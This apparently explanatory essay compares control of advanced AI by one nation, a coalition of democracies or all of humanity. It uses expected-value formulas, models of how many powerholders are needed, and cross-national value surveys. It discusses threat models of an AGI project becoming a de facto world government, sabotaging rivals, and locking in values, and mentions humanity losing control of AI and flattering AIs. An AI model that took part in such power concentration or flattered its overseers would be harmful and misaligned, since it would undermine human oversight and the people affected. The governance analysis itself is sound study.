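# Control of Advanced AI by One Nation, by a Coalition of Democracies, or by All of Humanity

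## What are the choices, and how can they be compared?

The debate over control of advanced AI is about who should build the most capable AI systems, direct their use and benefit from them. Writers usually compare control by one country (most have the United States in mind), control by a coalition of democracies, and control shared by all countries. Some researchers expect advanced AI to let whoever controls it shape the world for centuries or longer, which would make this choice more important than it is for most technologies.

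Writers sometimes define the main terms differently. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a less demanding definition, AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go well beyond either kind of AGI and far outdo the best people in nearly every field. Rendall and his co-authors suggest it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice.

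A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals, whatever they did. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds the condition that the holder can keep this position indefinitely. This connects the idea to lock-in, in which institutions or values become fixed for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) takes its definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, it is notably uncertain before lock-in how some feature of society will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance.

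A dominant power could use AGI to keep a society from changing long after its rulers die, even if their successors want other things. It could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, store copies of the AGI in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. A single country could also do this within its own borders, without ruling other countries.

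### Could one state get that far ahead?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the fullest argument that a single AI project could become a world government. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is to give the project's own governing board the last word. If the AGI then helps build successively better AI until the project has superintelligence, the board will command systems that might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects. Unless other countries step in early, the project will then be a world government in practice. Its leaders could hand power back, for instance by publishing the model, but that would be their decision.

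Forethought calls these capabilities speculative and its note a work in progress. The note's argument depends on how fast the improvement is, how long it lasts, how little the leading project needs from outsiders, and who runs the project. A government can monitor and seize a private company, but no higher authority can do the same to a government, although other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips. A coalition that included the chipmaking countries would be even harder to stop, so bringing more governments into the project weakens outside checks on it.

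*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) finds that automating AI research could greatly accelerate AI progress. The 22 co-authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They cite estimates of how much extra progress in AI software comes from extra research effort. If those returns held after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would run ten times faster within about a year and a half. At that speed, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, and scarce computing power could slow the acceleration.

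Others doubt that a lead of this sort would bring dominance. James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, and Rendall and colleagues report his view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. An article from the Institute for Law & AI argues that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if it fails, everyone is in danger whoever wins. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) explains that early economic leads may also erode as rivals invest and imitate, though AGI could differ from past technologies in ways that let a leader keep its advantage.

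Nobody knows yet whether a single AI project could come to govern the world. If none can, the choice among the three arrangements matters much less. But believing that one project could dominate can do harm even if the belief is false. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that expecting an overwhelming and enduring advantage drives an all-out race, which itself endangers national security.

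### The three arrangements

Control by one state has official backing in the United States, where the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines an extreme form, in which the government gathers all AGI development into one project under its direct control, perhaps using the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept its contracts. A state could also exercise looser control by regulating private firms on its territory.

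In a coalition of democracies, several governments would pool money, chips and talent, and each would have some power over the result. In one version, the entente strategy, the coalition gains a clear lead and then sets terms for other states.

Worldwide inclusion covers the widest range of arrangements. In the strongest form, every country votes on how AI develops, perhaps through the United Nations. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) outlines a weaker form, a convention that would be triggered once AI crossed agreed thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call other nations together to draft treaties. A promise to send everyone some of the proceeds from AI is weaker still.

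These arrangements are hard to tell apart because "control" can mean building the AI, deciding how people use it, or receiving its benefits. In Forethought's plan for a coalition, for example, contracted companies would build the AI, only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, and non-members that stopped training frontier models would still receive a share of the equity. The plan would therefore share benefits more widely than decisions. The reverse is also possible, if many countries vote on an AI whose profits go to a few investors.

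Decisions deserve the most attention of the three, because whoever makes them can usually change who benefits. A country that receives income from AI but has no vote depends on the deciders to keep their word, and it could not make them do so if they had a decisive strategic advantage.

### What it means to preserve value

We can judge how much value an arrangement preserves by comparing the future it would lead to with the best one humanity could realistically have had. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) provides a scale for this. Extinction with no morally valuable successor scores 0, and a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go scores 1. Scores in between are defined by gambles. For example, a future scores 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between a future that scores 1 and extinction. The paper calls futures that score above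 0.5 "mostly great". Futures worse than extinction score below 0.

On this scale, a future can fail badly without its inhabitants noticing. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and almost entirely free, on an Earth restored to nature, with no tyrant or catastrophe. But if a larger population of flourishing beings makes the world better, and these people never settle more than one solar system, they have forgone nearly all the value they could have created. They might also own vast numbers of digital minds that have moral claims of their own. Or they might pursue only conscious pleasure when knowledge and friendship also matter, or knowledge and friendship when only pleasure matters.

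The underlying model treats value as a product of several things that all have to go right. If five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their expected average is 0.5, but their expected product is only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others still scores only about 0.034. The model is simplified, and real factors would surely affect one another, but it explains how one mistake can destroy so much value. Four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average 0.74, but their product is below 0.07.

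A future can score low without being bleak. Our own world without its harm and pain might reach only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value, as a contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* pointed out. Success can also be likely even when the target is narrow, because people can aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of aircraft, which are common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

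Much depends on whether value keeps rising in proportion to resources. If it does, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, and arrangements could differ enormously depending on what their leaders did with the rest of the universe. If value levels off early, common-sense utopia might already be close to the best possible outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difference with made-up scores for common-sense utopia of 0.0001 on a view where value is proportional to resources and 0.8 on views where it has an upper limit. Someone who accepts the 0.8 should mostly want an arrangement that avoids disaster and tyranny, and may not care much which of the three does so.

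A view that puts a ceiling on value can still be hard to satisfy if good and bad things add up separately and each levels off. A civilisation spread across the universe would then have reached the limit on good things, so more of them could not make up for the bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a single star system's worth of bad things would keep such a civilisation from being mostly great. On this view, the best arrangement is the one most likely to prevent cruelty everywhere, which would be hard for any government. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views are easy to satisfy, though their method leaves out views on which some futures cannot be compared at all.

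Fairness can enter the comparison as part of what makes a future good, or as a limit on what anyone has a right to do. In the first case, a world in which most people had no say loses value however well its rulers treat them. In the second, even an arrangement that scores well should not be imposed on people who never agreed to it. Forethought concedes that its short list of founding members is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and defends it only as perhaps the best feasible option. A reader who gives fairness heavy weight could accept every estimate of risk in this debate and still prefer worldwide inclusion.

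### Four factors

The comparison comes down to four estimates for each arrangement: the chance R that countries can reach it, the chance S that they get there without disaster, the chance H that power inside it stays shared, and the value V of the future if so. Multiplying them gives a first score. But failure does not always mean a score of 0. Power may fall to one faction, leaving a future with some lower value A, and countries that fail to agree will get some other arrangement, worth F. Counting disaster as 0, the full sum is:

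Expected value = R × S × [H × V + (1 − H) × A] + (1 − R) × F

Suppose, using invented numbers, that S and H are 0.8, A is 0.05 and F is 0.15 for both a coalition and worldwide inclusion. Suppose also that the worldwide arrangement would bring a better future (0.5 against 0.4) but has a one-in-ten chance of coming about, against four in ten for the coalition. Pursuing the coalition then scores about 0.20 and pursuing the worldwide arrangement about 0.17. Pursuing the worldwide arrangement scores higher once its chance of coming about passes roughly one in four.

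Forethought makes a similar argument about reaching an arrangement. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a lot of power, so pushing hard for it might end with the United States going alone. In the formula, R and F would both be low.

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to build advanced AI could lead to disaster if a rival wins, the race starts a war, or humanity loses control of the AI. Leaving countries out can make all three more likely, because a government that expects to live under someone else's world government has reason to steal the model, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to have large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty.

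*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) illustrates how sharing control could make a project less likely to become autocratic. If any democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic, the risk is 20% with one leader in charge, but 0.16% (0.2 to the fourth power) if four leaders would all have to conspire. This assumes the four leaders' choices are independent, which they would not be if a wave of authoritarian politics spread across their countries. Ebenezer Dukakis, replying to the note, raised the related worry that several democracies might behave as one electorate and fail together, because voters often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots.

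Forethought also thinks that admitting every country would make this risk worse. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people called rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition. The survey measured attitudes to domestic government, so it is weaker evidence of how governments would vote in a world body. The countries that MacAskill and Hadshar list also do not include China.

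The value of the result depends partly on how many people hold power and how much their values differ. Forethought counts people in powers of ten, so moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more (or nearly two, starting from exactly a hundred million). This assumes that each tenfold increase in people matters equally and that a coalition really would represent its hundreds of millions. If a dozen officials decided everything without consulting anyone, the coalition would be about one power of ten above a single ruler.

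## Does it matter how many people hold power, and how different they are?

Counting people in powers of ten assumes that each extra person matters less as the group grows. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) uses simple models to estimate how many powerholders, meaning people with a real say over the future's resources, would give humanity the best chance of a near-best future. The estimate is roughly 10,000 to a million, if any two powerholders differ as much as two random people alive today.

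A national electorate is larger than that, and a cabinet or the board of an AI company is far smaller. So on these models, it matters much more whether ordinary citizens hold power than whether foreigners hold it too. Forethought warns that the result is very sensitive to guesses, and suspects that the ideal number is above the range. The models leave out the unfairness of extreme concentration, the coups and other illegitimate acts that can produce it, and the kind of people who tend to end up in power.

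### Rare people with the right values

In a hypothetical auction of galaxies, most bidders want a good life for people like themselves and care little about the rest of the universe once they have it. Forethought calls these bidders easygoers. They push up prices in the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, but resources farther out stay cheap.

Two rarer kinds of people want those distant resources. Bodhisattvas, named after Buddhist figures devoted to helping others, would fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse societies of flourishing beings. Rivals would use the same resources in incompatible ways, such as keeping space pristine or filling it with copies of themselves. The model, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, assumes that bodhisattvas have the correct values and that both groups are equally wealthy on average. The value of the future is then the share of distant resources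 that bodhisattvas control, B/(B + R), where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R is the number of rivals.

Let p be the chance that a random powerholder is a bodhisattva, q the chance that they are a rival, and N the number of powerholders. Each one is an easygoer with probability 1 − p − q, so all of them are easygoers with probability (1 − p − q)^N. In that case nobody does anything much with the distant galaxies, and the future scores about zero. Otherwise the group contains at least one bodhisattva or rival, and each such person is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q). However many of them there are, the bodhisattvas' expected share is therefore p/(p + q). Multiplying this by the chance that the group contains any of them gives:

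Expected share of value = [p/(p + q)] × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people, the bodhisattvas' expected share is 0.01% under a single ruler, about 1% with a hundred powerholders, 43% with 10,000, and 50% with a million. In a small group, each new member is another chance of including a bodhisattva, so the expected share rises almost in proportion to the group's size. In a large group, new members bring in bodhisattvas and rivals at the same rate, so the share stays near 50%.

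Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought guesses that between 0.1% and 50% of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of the remainder have the right moral intuitions to start from. Multiplying these figures gives a range from one person in a million to one in four. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, and rivals are always as common as bodhisattvas, then each tenfold increase in powerholders adds about nine percentage points to the expected share, up to about a million powerholders.

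Rivals might be much more common than that. If 1 person in 100 is a rival and 1 in 10,000 a bodhisattva, the expected share in this model never rises above 1%, and expanding the group beyond a few hundred people adds almost nothing to it.

Easygoers add no value in the model, however decent they are, because, unlike bodhisattvas, they do not aim for the narrow range of futures that come close to the best. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people will have to try hard to bring such a future about.

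### Goods that everyone values a little

Suppose instead that most people want distant galaxies, each for a different purpose. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, shows how these people could still agree on something better. A moral public good is something that many people value for moral reasons but nobody values enough to fund alone, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

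In the essay's example, a million people own a galaxy each. They all place some value on civilisations of happy people, but each values simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Without an agreement, they all fill their galaxies with copies of themselves. If they agree to switch together, each gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of happy civilisations, which they value as much as a thousand galaxies of their own copies.

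Suppose each person values a dollar spent on a shared good at m times a dollar spent on their own project. If N people agree to contribute a dollar each, each of them gives up a value of 1 and gets m × N, so the deal is worthwhile only if N is at least 1/m. When m is one in a thousand, a thousand people break even, but a hundred officials will keep their dollars even if they all care about the shared good.

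In its essay on moral diversity, Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders, up to a million, then makes another sixth of the range workable. Forethought doubts that m is much smaller than one in a million, because people may be unable to tell a very weak preference from none, and because they might find a better deal with a smaller group who share more of their values.

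The earlier essay is more open to extreme ratios. In one of its examples, 10 billion people share $100 trillion and value their own projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good. They also buy basics such as food and shelter, which matter a lot at first but less as they buy more. A single ruler with all the money would spend $400 on basics and the rest on personal projects. If the 10 billion split the money evenly but could not coordinate, they would spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on personal projects and nothing on the shared good. If they could coordinate, they would spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on the shared good.

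At that ratio, no group of fewer than 5 billion people would fund any of the shared good. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, so even an alliance of every democracy might be too small. Humanity as a whole would be large enough. This is the clearest case in which leaving countries out destroys value, but it depends on a ratio that Forethought calls only "somewhat plausible".

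Having many people in power helps fund shared goods only if they can enforce an agreement to pay, since everyone would prefer that the others pay. The essay considers a contract that takes effect only if 90% of people sign it. With a thousand people who value a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on their own projects, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001% as much, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signatory would pay $1 and get $900 of value. Superintelligence might not solve the problem, and might even let people edit their own values so that they no longer want the good.

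Forethought therefore thinks that taxes, spent by a government in which many people have a vote, are currently the best way to fund shared goods. This favours a nation over a loose world body, because nations can already tax their citizens and the United Nations cannot. Giving everyone in the world a share of power without a common treasury could even lead to less spending on these goods than a dictator would choose. For one family of preferences with diminishing returns, the essay shows that spending on shared goods is lowest when many people hold resources and cannot coordinate, higher under one ruler, and highest when many people coordinate.

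Even if everyone shared power, people might not fund what everyone values. Someone who values their nation's benefit 100 times as much as a universal good would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. A world electorate might therefore split into national blocs that each fund their own glory. The most popular goods might also be worthless or bad, such as the excessive punishment of wrongdoers. People with very different worldviews already agree on goods like health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought is unconvinced that this agreement shows their values will converge.

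A stranger form of cooperation, with beings far beyond Earth, would make the number of powerholders here matter much less. A large enough universe or multiverse may contain huge numbers of beings who make decisions in much the same way as we do. If a ruler chose a widely valued good over a personal project, that choice would be evidence that many of those beings were doing the same. Forethought points out that even a dictator could therefore have reason to fund shared goods, with no incentive to free-ride. But the dictator would have to accept an unusual theory of decision-making and believe that those other beings exist.

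### Arguing with equals

People may also reach better values if they have to defend them. A dictator could end up surrounded by people whose lives depend on him, and a clique from one party would hear little disagreement. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred, as long as they belong to different camps and keep talking to one another. There is no benefit if each withdraws into a circle of friends and flattering AIs.

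A larger group could also include people who champion unusual values. Perhaps most people care mainly about conscious experience and have overlooked some other kind of good that they would recognise if someone argued for it. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society gains when people explore unusual moral visions, because a few of these turn out to be real advances. In principle, people without power could explore such visions too, but they might have no access to superintelligent AI and might be afraid to annoy the people they rely on.

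Society may not need a separate champion for every view, because some powerholders might ask their AIs to build the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. If between one person in 10 and one in 10,000 would do this, a group of 10,000 would probably include at least one such person, so the essay counts no further gains from champions above about that size.

### People who would destroy everything

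A larger group is also more likely to contain someone who would cause a disaster. Forethought gives the example of a person who values expanding through space as fast as possible and starts a race that wastes most of the resources there. Another person might extort concessions from everyone else by threatening to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy the universe.

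If one such destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero, and d is the chance that a random powerholder is one, the formula becomes:

Expected share of value = [p/(p + q)] × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and one in a million is a destroyer, the expected share is 43% with 10,000 powerholders, 45% with 100,000, 18% with a million and almost nothing with 10 million. Forethought makes what it calls a "wild guess" that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, and on that basis estimates that the best number of powerholders is about 10,000.

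The result holds only if one person can destroy everything without the others stopping them, which the essay considers rather unlikely. Other powerholders could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without making commitments that the others can check. An ordinary voter has no power to destroy everything. The danger comes from giving millions of people independent control of extremely powerful technology, which is different from giving them a vote on how a government uses it.

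### One nation, a coalition or everyone

The table applies Forethought's guesses to groups of different sizes. The first results column uses a rate of 1 in 10,000 for both bodhisattvas and rivals. In the second, both rates vary together from one in a million to one in four. The other two columns use the guessed ranges for m and for destroyers.

| Powerholders | Share of value, rates of 1 in 10,000 | Share of value, rates uncertain | Chance that a deal on shared goods is worthwhile | Chance of no destroyer |
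|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ruler | 0.01% | 2% | 0% | almost 100% |
| 300 officials | 3% | 22% | 41% | over 99% |
| 10,000 people | 43% | 37% | 67% | 91% |
| 1 million people | 50% | 50% | 100% | 44% |
| 100 million citizens | 50% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 8 billion people | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

In all these models, a nation of 100 million citizens does as well as the whole world, unless one person can destroy everything. The nation already contains about 10,000 bodhisattvas and as many rivals, and giving power to the other 7.9 billion people would add more of both in the same proportion. Including them would still be fairer and might make war less likely.

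If 300 officials decide everything, the expected share falls from 50% to 3% in the first column and to 22% in the second. Control of a national project can pass from citizens to a few officials without a change to the constitution. Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours how a small group of oligarchs might make the decisions that matter while people still voted and grew rich. In the formula for comparing arrangements, the officials' score would represent A, the value of the future if power falls to one faction, and the citizens' score would represent V. When the gap between them is this large, H, the chance that power stays shared, can easily matter more than the number of countries involved. A later section covers whether democracies would keep power shared.

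The same reasoning leads Forethought to worry more about coups by small groups than about rising inequality. If automation moved most wealth to owners of capital, there might still be millions of such owners.

### What the numbers depend on

Citizens in these models own resources and spend them as they like, whereas voters choose a government that spends resources for them. If 100 million people voted on a single use for every galaxy, a bodhisattva minority of 1 in 10,000 would have no influence unless it could persuade the others or offer them something in return. For the electorate's 50% to matter, the constitution would have to give citizens tradable shares or let minorities direct part of the budget. A nation that did so could do better than a world government that settled everything by majority vote.

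Powerholders will also resemble one another more than random humans do. If people's values come in clusters, so that every 100 citizens count as only one independent person, a nation of 100 million would be equivalent to a million random people, which is still enough. Even if every 10,000 citizens counted as one, the nation would be equivalent to 10,000 people and would score 43% in the first column. But 300 officials who all came from one administration or one AI company might be equivalent to only a handful of people, and Forethought thinks its models are least reliable for groups that small.

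The result also depends on the guessed rates. If bodhisattvas and rivals were each one in a billion, a thousand times rarer than Forethought's lowest estimate, a nation of 100 million would have an expected share of only 9%, while all 8 billion people would still have 50%. The case for one nation therefore assumes that good values are uncommon but not extremely rare.

For large groups, the result depends only on the ratio of p to q. A nation with two bodhisattvas for every rival would have an expected share of 67%, and one with two rivals for every bodhisattva would have 33%. If the world as a whole had equal numbers, control by everyone would lead to a worse future than control by the first nation, but a better one than control by the second. The size of the electorate doesn't matter here, and neither does its variety in the ordinary sense. A nation with a hundred religions could have a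 worse ratio than a uniform one. Surveys can show how far nations' values differ, but they do not directly measure how many people would devote most of their wealth to the right cause after long reflection.

Someone who did not know whether their nation was better or worse than the world could treat worldwide inclusion as insurance. This does not help if value is strictly proportional to the bodhisattvas' share, because a nation where that share is equally likely to be 90% or 10% averages 50%, the same as a world where it is certain to be 50%. It does help if the first resources in good hands achieve the most. For example, if value grew with the square root of the share, the nation would average 0.63 and the world would score 0.71.

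A ceiling on value would make a bigger difference, because easygoers might then produce a nearly ideal future by themselves. Forethought thinks diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for moral diversity. But diminishing returns in what people want for themselves can favour a single ruler. Suppose each person spends one unit of resources on private wants and the rest on shared goods. A ruler with B units would spend B − 1 on shared goods, while N citizens with B units between them would spend B − N. If B is the resources of many galaxies and N is 8 billion, though, the two amounts may be almost the same.

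Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, without raising it when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. Forethought finds that if powerholders behave the same way, neither coordination nor a wider distribution of resources will increase the share of their wealth that goes to shared goods.

### Could a single ruler choose well?

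Some writers on AI risk think that one ruler, or a very small group, might govern the future well. They argue that most past tyranny came from insecurity, greed and bad information. Rulers feared rivals who might kill them, and they needed other people's labour and land. Leopold II of Belgium, for example, brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Officials also told rulers what they wanted to hear. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, a party chief promised to triple meat deliveries and slaughtered so many animals that later production collapsed.

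On one view, sharing power over advanced AI is more dangerous than concentrating it. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have accurate advice, no rivals to fear and no need for anyone's labour. Making everyone on Earth rich would take almost none of the ruler's resources. Most people wish others at least slightly well, so a secure ruler with centuries to think might become steadily kinder. Many people with their own powerful AIs, however, might race to build weapons and strike first.

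This argument is a claim about p, the chance that a given person is or becomes a bodhisattva, because the formula reduces to p when that person rules alone. Forethought's guesses for p range from one in a million to one in four. The optimist thinks that secure power and good advice would raise it much further. No past ruler has been secure in this way, so the record of past dictators cannot settle the matter.

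There are still good reasons to doubt the claim. The people who seize power are not a random sample, and the struggle for it rewards ruthlessness. A ruler would have to ask the AI for criticism, and could just as easily tell it to be gentle. He could also lock in his values while he felt certain of them, and any second thoughts might come too late. And a kind ruler who made everyone on Earth happy but kept the rest of the universe for a pet project would still be an easygoer or a rival, so the future would score almost nothing unless value has a ceiling.

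Even on the optimist's numbers, a few more rulers would be better than one. If one person in four became a bodhisattva and one in four a rival, a single ruler would have an expected share of 25%, and ten rulers would have almost 50%. Having ten rulers would also make it less likely that a sadist controlled everything, an outcome that could be worse than extinction and so below zero, the lowest value these models allow. To prefer a single ruler, the optimist would have to think that ten people with superintelligent AI were likely to fight, and that the danger of war outweighed both gains.

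## How much of humanity's variety of values does one country contain?

The models assume that powerholders differ from each other as much as two people picked at random from all of humanity. Citizens of one nation may differ less, because they share schools, laws, news and often a religion. Surveys can measure how much less, at least for ordinary attitudes.

Suppose researchers score people all over the world on one trait, such as patience. The variance is the average squared distance between a person's score and the world average, and it splits exactly into two parts:

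Total variance = variance of the country averages + average variance within countries

The between-country share of variance is the variance in country averages divided by the total variance in individual scores. It would be 0% if every country had the same average and 100% if everyone within each country had the same score.

We can also use this share to work out how much less two people from the same country differ than two people from anywhere in the world. If the share is 10%, the average squared difference is 10% smaller within the country, so the typical difference is about 5% smaller (the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95). If the share is 40%, the typical difference is about 23% smaller. The share can be small even if nearly everyone in the world agrees, so a small share doesn't mean that people disagree a lot.

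### Patience, generosity and trust

In 2012 the polling company Gallup put the twelve questions of the Global Preference Survey to about 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*) chose the questions by running experiments with real stakes and keeping the wordings that best predicted what people did.

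To measure altruism, the researchers asked respondents how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate and how willing they were to give to good causes. To measure patience, they had respondents choose five times between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months, raising or lowering the later payment after each answer. They scaled the sums to each country's median household income.

The first results column gives the between-country shares that Falk and colleagues measured. The other two adjust them for random error in people's answers.

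| Trait | Measured share | If retest correlation is 0.5 | If retest correlation is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 27% | 41% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 25% | 37% |
| Positive reciprocity (returning favours) | 12.0% | 24% | 36% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 18% | 27% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 16% | 25% |
| Negative reciprocity (punishing unfairness) | 7.0% | 14% | 21% |

The adjustment is needed because the same person often answers differently on another day. These inconsistencies inflate the measured variation within countries, but they mostly cancel out in a national average of a thousand people. Dividing the measured between-country share by the retest correlation, which is how closely people's answers on two occasions agree, corrects for this. Falk and colleagues say this correlation is typically 0.5 to 0.6 for single questions like theirs, and they treat 0.33 as very conservative. They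 are confident that the true share does not exceed 50% for any of the six traits.

The true shares are therefore probably nearer a fifth than a tenth. This correction deals only with random error, though. If a whole nation reads a translated question in an unusual way, or tends to pick the ends of a scale, countries look more different than they are.

Most of the variety within a country also exists among citizens of similar age, sex and self-rated skill at maths. Falk and colleagues found that these three characteristics and country together explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, depending on the trait.

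National averages still differ by more than chance would readily explain in about four-fifths of all possible pairs of countries, and on each trait the most distant countries are at least one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) apart. The United States, Canada and Australia together average 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean for patience, while South America averages 0.21 below it. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group is more patient than a random South American about three times in four.

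These gaps matter most when a country decides as a unit. If 10% of the variation in values is between countries, the average view in a typical country is about as far from the world average as the average view of ten people picked at random from all of humanity. If the share is 20%, it is about as far off as the average view of five such people. So a nation of 100 million can contain most of the world's variety of values while its majority view is a poor guide to the world's majority view.

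### Basic values

Preferences about money and risk are only a small part of what people care about. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts people's guiding principles into ten basic values, such as benevolence, security, conformity and power. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three datasets that measured values in different ways. The first covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two used representative samples, with 42,359 people from 19 European countries in one and 84,887 people from 62 countries in the other.

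Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most in all three of their datasets. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values linked to autonomy, relationships with others, and competence. Only conformity seemed to be a value that people within a culture share and that distinguishes their culture from others. The study also ruled out the possibility that these results arose because people rate themselves against their neighbours or because people in different countries use rating scales differently.

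Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*, used a short version of Schwartz's values questions and found that country accounted for 8% of the variance on average. Country accounted for 7% of the variance in personality. They describe these results as in line with earlier estimates, including Fischer and Schwartz's.

Agreement about which values are important is different evidence from a finding that only a small share of the variation in values lies between countries. It suggests that one nation would leave out little because people's values vary less overall. But people who agree that benevolence matters may still disagree about who deserves it and what they should give up for it.

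A more direct test is to group people by their whole pattern of values and see which groups each country contains. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt did this in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, using answers from 61,299 people in 33 countries, including Russia, Turkey and Israel. They used a statistical method to sort people with similar answers into six types. Every country contained all six types. The largest, with 38% of people, had the mildest preferences.

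The six types were more evenly balanced in Nordic and Western European countries than in post-communist and Mediterranean ones, so on this measure a rich democracy would have more variety than its neighbours. But six types are a coarse classification, so a country could contain all of them and still lack some outlook that is rare elsewhere.

### Religion, family and nation

Saucier and colleagues deliberately asked about far more than the usual values. In 2012, 8,883 people, nearly all of them college students, answered 281 questions each. They came from 33 countries with about two-thirds of the world's population. The analysis covered 30 of these countries, leaving out the small samples from Australia, Ireland and the Netherlands partly to give countries of European origin less weight. On average, country accounted for 12% of the variance in answers to a question, close to the figures from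 the Global Preference Survey.

The average was 34% for religious devotion and reached 39% for how often people prayed or attended services. It was 23% for ethnonationalism, the sacred attachment to one's own people, its ancestors and its homeland. Questions about family values averaged 16%, but those about the father's authority in the home averaged 20%.

Several of the widest gaps between countries concern who should rule. Country accounted for 33% of the variance in agreement that religion should play the most important role in civil affairs, 28% in support for tough leaders who silence troublemakers and restore traditional values, and 21% in belief in the superiority of one's own ethnic group. People deciding how to govern advanced AI would draw on attitudes like these more than on their willingness to wait until next year for a payment.

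The size of these gaps is uncertain because the sample consists of students. Students around the world have had similar amounts of schooling, which may hide differences between whole populations. But students in any one country are more alike than its population as a whole, which raises the share of variation between countries. Habits in using rating scales also raised that share. When Saucier and colleagues removed the effect of these habits, the average share fell from 34% to 26% for religious devotion and from 12% to 10% for all questions. The ranking of topics hardly changed.

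The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel wrote in 2010 that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies". Magun and colleagues dispute this, arguing that on Schwartz's values, the averages of European countries are close together compared with the spread of people within each country.

The two sides measured different things. One axis of Inglehart and Welzel's map of countries runs from traditional, religious values to secular ones, and Saucier and colleagues also found the widest gaps between countries on these values. The map's scores combine several questions, which cancels some of the random error that hides differences between countries. Even so, saying that differences between countries "dwarf" those within them implies that well over half of the variation lies between countries, and no single question in Saucier's survey came near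 that.

The gaps between countries on some of these topics have grown. The World Values Survey questioned 406,185 people between 1981 and 2022 in the 76 countries where it has run more than once. National averages moved apart on 27 of 40 values. The spread of averages more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and grew by 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of teaching children obedience. The share of people who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

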